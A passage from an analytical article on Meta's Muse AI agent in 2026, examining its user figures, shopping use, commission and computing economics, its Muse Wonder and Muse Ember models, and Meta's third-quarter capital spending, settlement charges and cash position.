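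European law would make the October plan for personalized ads harder to carry out. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to get a person's consent before combining data from services such as Instagram with data from their other products. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for failing to meet this standard, because it had made people choose between paying for a version without ads and accepting personalized ads. To link the agent to its ads in the EU, Meta would have to offer people a genuine way to refuse.

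The people mentioned in a user's messages would also have rights in the EU. Its data protection law exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes, so a user may keep notes about her friends, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that provides the means of processing that information. If Meta released the agent in Europe, the friend with the nut allergy could therefore ask what the company holds about him, and Meta would have to answer. He would also have grounds to demand that Meta delete the record.

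## Users, purchases and costs by the end of 2026

Many people tried the Muse agent despite doubts about its privacy. On a call with investors on 21 October 2026, six weeks after the release, Zuckerberg described how people were using it. Much of what he said is in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the call.

### Accounts and daily users

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up the agent, and about 25% of them, or 2.5 million, used it on any given day. An average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day in September, about 1,450 times as many. The agent was new and available in only a few countries, so the comparison mostly shows how many of Meta's users it had yet to reach.

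A daily rate of 25% can come from very different habits. If the same people came back every day, only 2.5 million would use the agent in a week, and the other 7.5 million would have given up on it. If each user instead had an independent one-in-four chance of using it each day, 87% would use it at least once a week:

1 − 0.75^7 ≈ 0.87

The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data showing that, some weeks after the launch, more than 4 million people were using the agent at least once a week. If the agent had fewer than 10 million accounts at that point, more than 40% of them were active each week.

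Only about 3 million of those weekly users had given the agent a prompt. The other million had used it in some other way, perhaps by reading a message it sent them. Even the invented messages that some Meta employees received could raise the number of users this way without helping anyone. If Zuckerberg's daily figure counts people the same way, and three-quarters of them also gave a prompt, about 1.9 million people a day were asking the agent to do something.

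Zuckerberg also said that more than twice as many people kept using the agent as had kept using Threads, Meta's text-based social network, at the same stage. Threads is an easy product to beat, because people could join with an existing Instagram account, and many presumably did so out of curiosity. His claim that the agent also did better than other AI apps did early on is more impressive, though he didn't name them in the translation.

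The agent passed ChatGPT to take first place in Apple's App Store ten days after its release, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). Zuckerberg said it had been first almost every day since. App store rankings mainly reflect recent downloads, so they favor a new, heavily promoted app over one that most interested people already have. The Muse agent also had no competition from OpenAI's dots for its first three weeks. PYMNTS expected the next contest to be harder because companies would have to persuade shoppers to hand over their passwords, inbox and payment details.

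### What people buy

Shopping was the most common use, with more than a quarter of users doing something related to it. The average order, including travel, was over $200. Plaid, a company that links apps to people's bank accounts, told Meta it had never seen so much traffic from another service's connector. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in the first week Meta had to ask Stripe, whose wallet pays for the agent's purchases, to raise its credit limits.

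These are good signs of demand, but it is hard to estimate sales from them. Someone who asks the agent to compare three vacuum cleaners and then buys none may count as a shopper. The average order also depends heavily on travel, so the median would have been more informative. If nine people each spend $50 on clothes and one spends $1,600 on flights, the average order is $205 but the median is $50.

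Zuckerberg's figures omit the number of orders, so outsiders can't calculate total sales from the average order value. They also omit returns, which would help show whether the agent chooses well. If people returned 20% of the coats their agents bought but only 10% of the coats they chose themselves, the agents would be making bad choices, even though every coat had counted as a sale.

The share of tasks that the agent finished correctly is also missing. It would be the most useful figure for anyone deciding whether to use the agent. Daily use is not a substitute, because people may open the agent every day either because it is reliable or because they have to check what it did.

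### Commissions and subscriptions

Meta still plans to fund the free agent through commissions and paid plans, including subscriptions for businesses. In September, PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026) raised the question of whether anyone would pay for it. The October figures do not include the number of subscribers, so this remains unclear. If one account in twenty paid $20 a month, Meta would earn $120 million a year, about what its ads bring in every four hours.

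Zuckerberg expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, according to Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. The apps already earn hundreds of dollars a year from each American user, so this is an ambitious target. With an assumed commission of 5%, Meta would earn $10 on a $200 order. If a quarter of accounts placed one such order a month, the average account would bring in:

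0.25 × $200 × 0.05 × 12 = $30 a year

The average account would have to spend $6,000 a year through the agent to bring in $300. A family that books its holidays and orders its groceries this way could easily spend that much, but the average also includes everyone who set up the agent and never bought anything with it.

The prediction may be easier to meet than it sounds. According to a clarification in Eastmoney's translation, the revenue figure covers what the agent's users bring in across all of Meta's apps. If that includes the ads they see on Instagram, a user who already brings in $250 a year would need to add only $50 through the agent to reach $300.

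Shops will pay the commission, but some will probably recover it through higher prices. Shops may also disagree with Meta about whether the agent helped make a sale. For example, a runner might ask the agent to reorder the shoes she buys every spring, and the shop would pay a commission on a sale it would have made anyway. If she had also seen an ad for the shoes on Instagram that week, the shop might pay Meta for both the ad and the commission.

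Analysts on the call asked about friction between agents and online sellers. According to Eastmoney, Meta and other companies had introduced an open protocol for agents to deal with each other. Meta's July guide to its business platform described no separate channel for a customer's agent, so the protocol is progress towards the "ecosystem" that Zuckerberg promised in April. It will be useful only if many shops and rival agents adopt it, and it is too early to tell whether they will.

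Meta is also trying to earn money from the agent earlier than it first suggested. In April, Zuckerberg put revenue last of his three milestones. In October, he set out to pursue more users, more revenue and lower computing costs at the same time. Sunny K S attributes the urgency to the costs in *Meta's Muse AI*. But Eastmoney's summary of the call suggests that AI products might not begin to add revenue until 2027, and that large-scale sales would take longer.

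### Why the agent is not available everywhere

Meta had not released the agent worldwide because it takes so much computing to run. A rough example shows the problem. A 20-step job costs about 15 cents at the prices Meta charged developers in July. If each account's agent does 30 such jobs a month, and the commissions are as assumed above, the monthly figures for an average account are:

| | At July prices | If computing becomes ten times cheaper |
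|---|---|---|
| Commission | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Computing | $4.50 | $0.45 |
| Profit or loss | −$2.00 | +$2.05 |

With 10 million accounts, Meta would lose $240 million a year, which it could easily afford, but with a billion accounts it would lose $24 billion. The real figures will differ, since nobody outside the company knows how many jobs the agents do or what they cost Meta. But if the average user costs Meta more than they bring in, a worldwide release would increase the loss.

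A release in poorer countries would also change the first row of the table. People there would probably place smaller orders, while their agents would need just as much computing.

Zuckerberg said he expected the agent to use computing at least ten times more efficiently within a year, and that it could become highly profitable within several years if such gains continued. Efficiency also determines how many people Meta can serve. Going from 10 million accounts to a billion, with the same use per account, would take 100 times the computing, or ten times with a tenfold efficiency gain. Meta says it is building enough capacity over the next few years to serve more than a billion people.

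A tenfold gain in a year is plausible because several smaller improvements multiply. If a smaller model cut the cost to a third, better use of stored text halved it, and new chips did 1.7 times as much work for the same money, the total gain would be:

3 × 2 × 1.7 ≈ 10

However, users may give a cheaper agent more work. If the agent becomes ten times more efficient but users give it five times as much work, the cost per user only halves. Zuckerberg did not say whether his target was for the cost per token, per task or per user, which makes it harder to check.

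### Muse Wonder and Muse Ember

Nine days before the call, Meta released a stronger model for the agent, Muse Wonder, along with a version called Muse Wonder Full. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder Meta's first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in the world. He said it had already improved the agent's answers and made people use it more and stay longer. Nine days is a short time to measure whether people stay, and some may have come back just to try the new model.

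Independent results are less favorable. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index. The firm gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65 the same month. It did not test Muse Wonder Full for that comparison, so Meta's best model may be closer to Claude's score. Muse Spark 1.3, the model Muse Wonder replaced, had scored 61 in September. Muse Wonder is unlikely to be weaker, so Artificial Analysis has presumably made its index harder since then, as it did earlier in the year.

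Muse Ember, which Meta had added by 9 November, may matter more to the agent plan. It scored 36, eight points below Muse Wonder, at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. Zuckerberg had said on the call that a smaller model with Muse Wonder's intelligence would follow soon. If he meant Muse Ember, it fell somewhat short of that.

Meta could use both models, sending easy jobs such as sorting email to Muse Ember and keeping Muse Wonder for hard ones. If 92% of the work went to Muse Ember, the total cost would fall to about a tenth:

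0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.02 ≈ 0.10

That alone would be enough to reach Zuckerberg's target. But it is hard to tell which jobs are easy enough for the cheap model. Even an email that the agent reads only to find a delivery date may contain a prompt injection. When the cheap model gets a job wrong, the user also has to notice the mistake and fix it. Meta would therefore need to compare how many tasks the two models complete and how well they resist attacks, as well as their prices.

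Zuckerberg also wants to earn more from the models by selling access to them. Training a model is a large fixed cost, so he argued that Meta should sell as much profitable inference as it can through its API, Muse Code and the new Enterprise Platform. The reasoning is sound as long as Meta has chips to spare. When it doesn't, a chip that serves a paying company can't also serve a free user's agent, and Meta will be tempted to put the paying company first.

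Meta's third use for the models was in its advertising business, where it had begun testing whether Muse Wonder could on its own improve the systems that recommend posts and ads. Even a small gain could be worth more than the agent's early commissions. A 1% increase in ad revenue would add about $2.5 billion a year at the third quarter's rate.

### Capital expenditure and free cash flow

Meta's operating cash flow was roughly flat across the first three quarters of 2026, while its capital expenditure rose by about 75%. The table combines figures from Meta, Xinhua and 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026).

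| Quarter of 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

In July Meta raised the bottom of its forecast for the year from $125 billion to $130 billion, and in October it raised it again to $135 billion. The top stayed at $145 billion. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so the forecast implies a very large fourth quarter:

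$135 billion − $85.8 billion = $49.2 billion

$145 billion − $85.8 billion = $59.2 billion

That would be 40–70% more than in the third quarter. Some of it could still slip into 2027 if suppliers deliver late.

Free cash flow will almost certainly stay negative if Meta spends this much. The company expects fourth-quarter revenue of $73–76 billion, up to $11.4 billion more than in the third quarter. Even if Meta reached the top of that range, turned all the extra revenue into cash and spent only the minimum, free cash flow would be about:

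$32.8 billion + $11.4 billion − $49.2 billion = −$5.0 billion

The actual figure could differ because customers and suppliers don't always pay in the same quarter, but some of the extra revenue will certainly go toward costs.

The shares nevertheless rose in after-hours trading following the results. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, put the gain at more than 5%, while Veiga put it at 2.9% somewhat later. In April the shares had fallen nearly 9% when Meta raised its forecast, and in July they fell 10%, according to Stanciuc. Gerut thought investors were now paying more attention to revenue growth and the popularity of the new AI tools. Investors were also less surprised, since analysts already expected Meta to spend about $140 billion in 2026, the middle of the new range and over $14 billion more than they had expected in April.

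Little of the revenue growth came from agents. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of the $64.6 billion in third-quarter revenue. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier, at prices 14% higher. Non-advertising revenue from Meta's apps grew 59%, but only to $1.1 billion. The Muse agent was out for only three weeks of the quarter, so it could not have added much.

### The legal settlement and the cost of AI

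Operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion, mainly because of a legal settlement rather than AI. In August Meta settled a case with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, and it took a $9.89 billion charge for this in the quarter. Without the charge, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, 11% more than a year earlier.

AI and other running costs were still growing faster than revenue. Meta (2026) reported total costs of $51.6 billion, up from $30.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Without the settlement, costs were $41.7 billion, up 36%, while revenue grew 26%. Besides legal costs, Li attributed the growth to infrastructure and to AI tokens, which Meta was still buying from rivals while presenting its own models as among the best.

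Free cash flow turned negative because capital expenditure rose by $3.8 billion, not because of the settlement. Cash from operations was slightly higher than in the second quarter. Gerut reported that Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. An accounting charge reduces profit at once, but free cash flow falls only as Meta makes the payments.

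Unlike operating income, net income rose. It more than tripled to $9.9 billion, because a one-off tax charge of $15.9 billion had reduced the 2025 figure. Without that charge and the settlement, net income would have risen about 2%, from about $18.6 billion to about $19 billion.

The settlement also explains why Meta raised its forecast of total expenses for 2026 from $165–169 billion in July to $175–179 billion in October. The $10 billion increase is almost exactly the size of the charge, so Meta's forecast of its other expenses hardly changed.

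Meta may face another legal cost. On the day of the results, a judge in New Mexico ordered the company to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and Meta plans to appeal. The penalty is less than Meta spent on data centers and equipment in the third quarter.

### How Meta can keep paying

Zuckerberg said that Meta could expand the agent first and make it profitable later because the core business produces so much cash. By the third quarter, Meta was spending all of that cash on capital expenditure, so it has begun to rely more on its savings and on borrowing. It raised $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter. Its cash and securities fell from $90.3 billion in June to $82.4 billion in September, slightly less than its debt of $83.7 billion.

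At this level Meta can afford several quarters of negative free cash flow. If its savings fell by $10 billion a quarter, they would last about two years, and lenders would probably still lend to a company with such a large advertising business. Spending at the fourth quarter's rate for years would be harder, since $50–60 billion a quarter is $200–240 billion a year, well above what the company's operations now bring in.

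Meta also announced new Class C shares for January 2027. The shares will be listed but carry no votes, so Meta can use them to raise money, buy companies and pay employees without weakening Zuckerberg's control. It said it had no specific plan to raise money with them.

Meta expects to save some money at Reality Labs, the division that makes its glasses and virtual reality headsets. It expects the division's loss to fall from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027, as it slows its work on virtual reality and gives priority to personal AI. That saving of $3–4 billion is small compared with the capital forecast. The glasses remain part of the agent plan, and Zuckerberg said the agent would arrive on them in November. He doesn't aim to make much profit on the hardware, and hopes people who wear the glasses will pay for subscriptions to the agent. He also mentioned a new device,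 Muse Charm, which had gone from concept to mass production in under a year.
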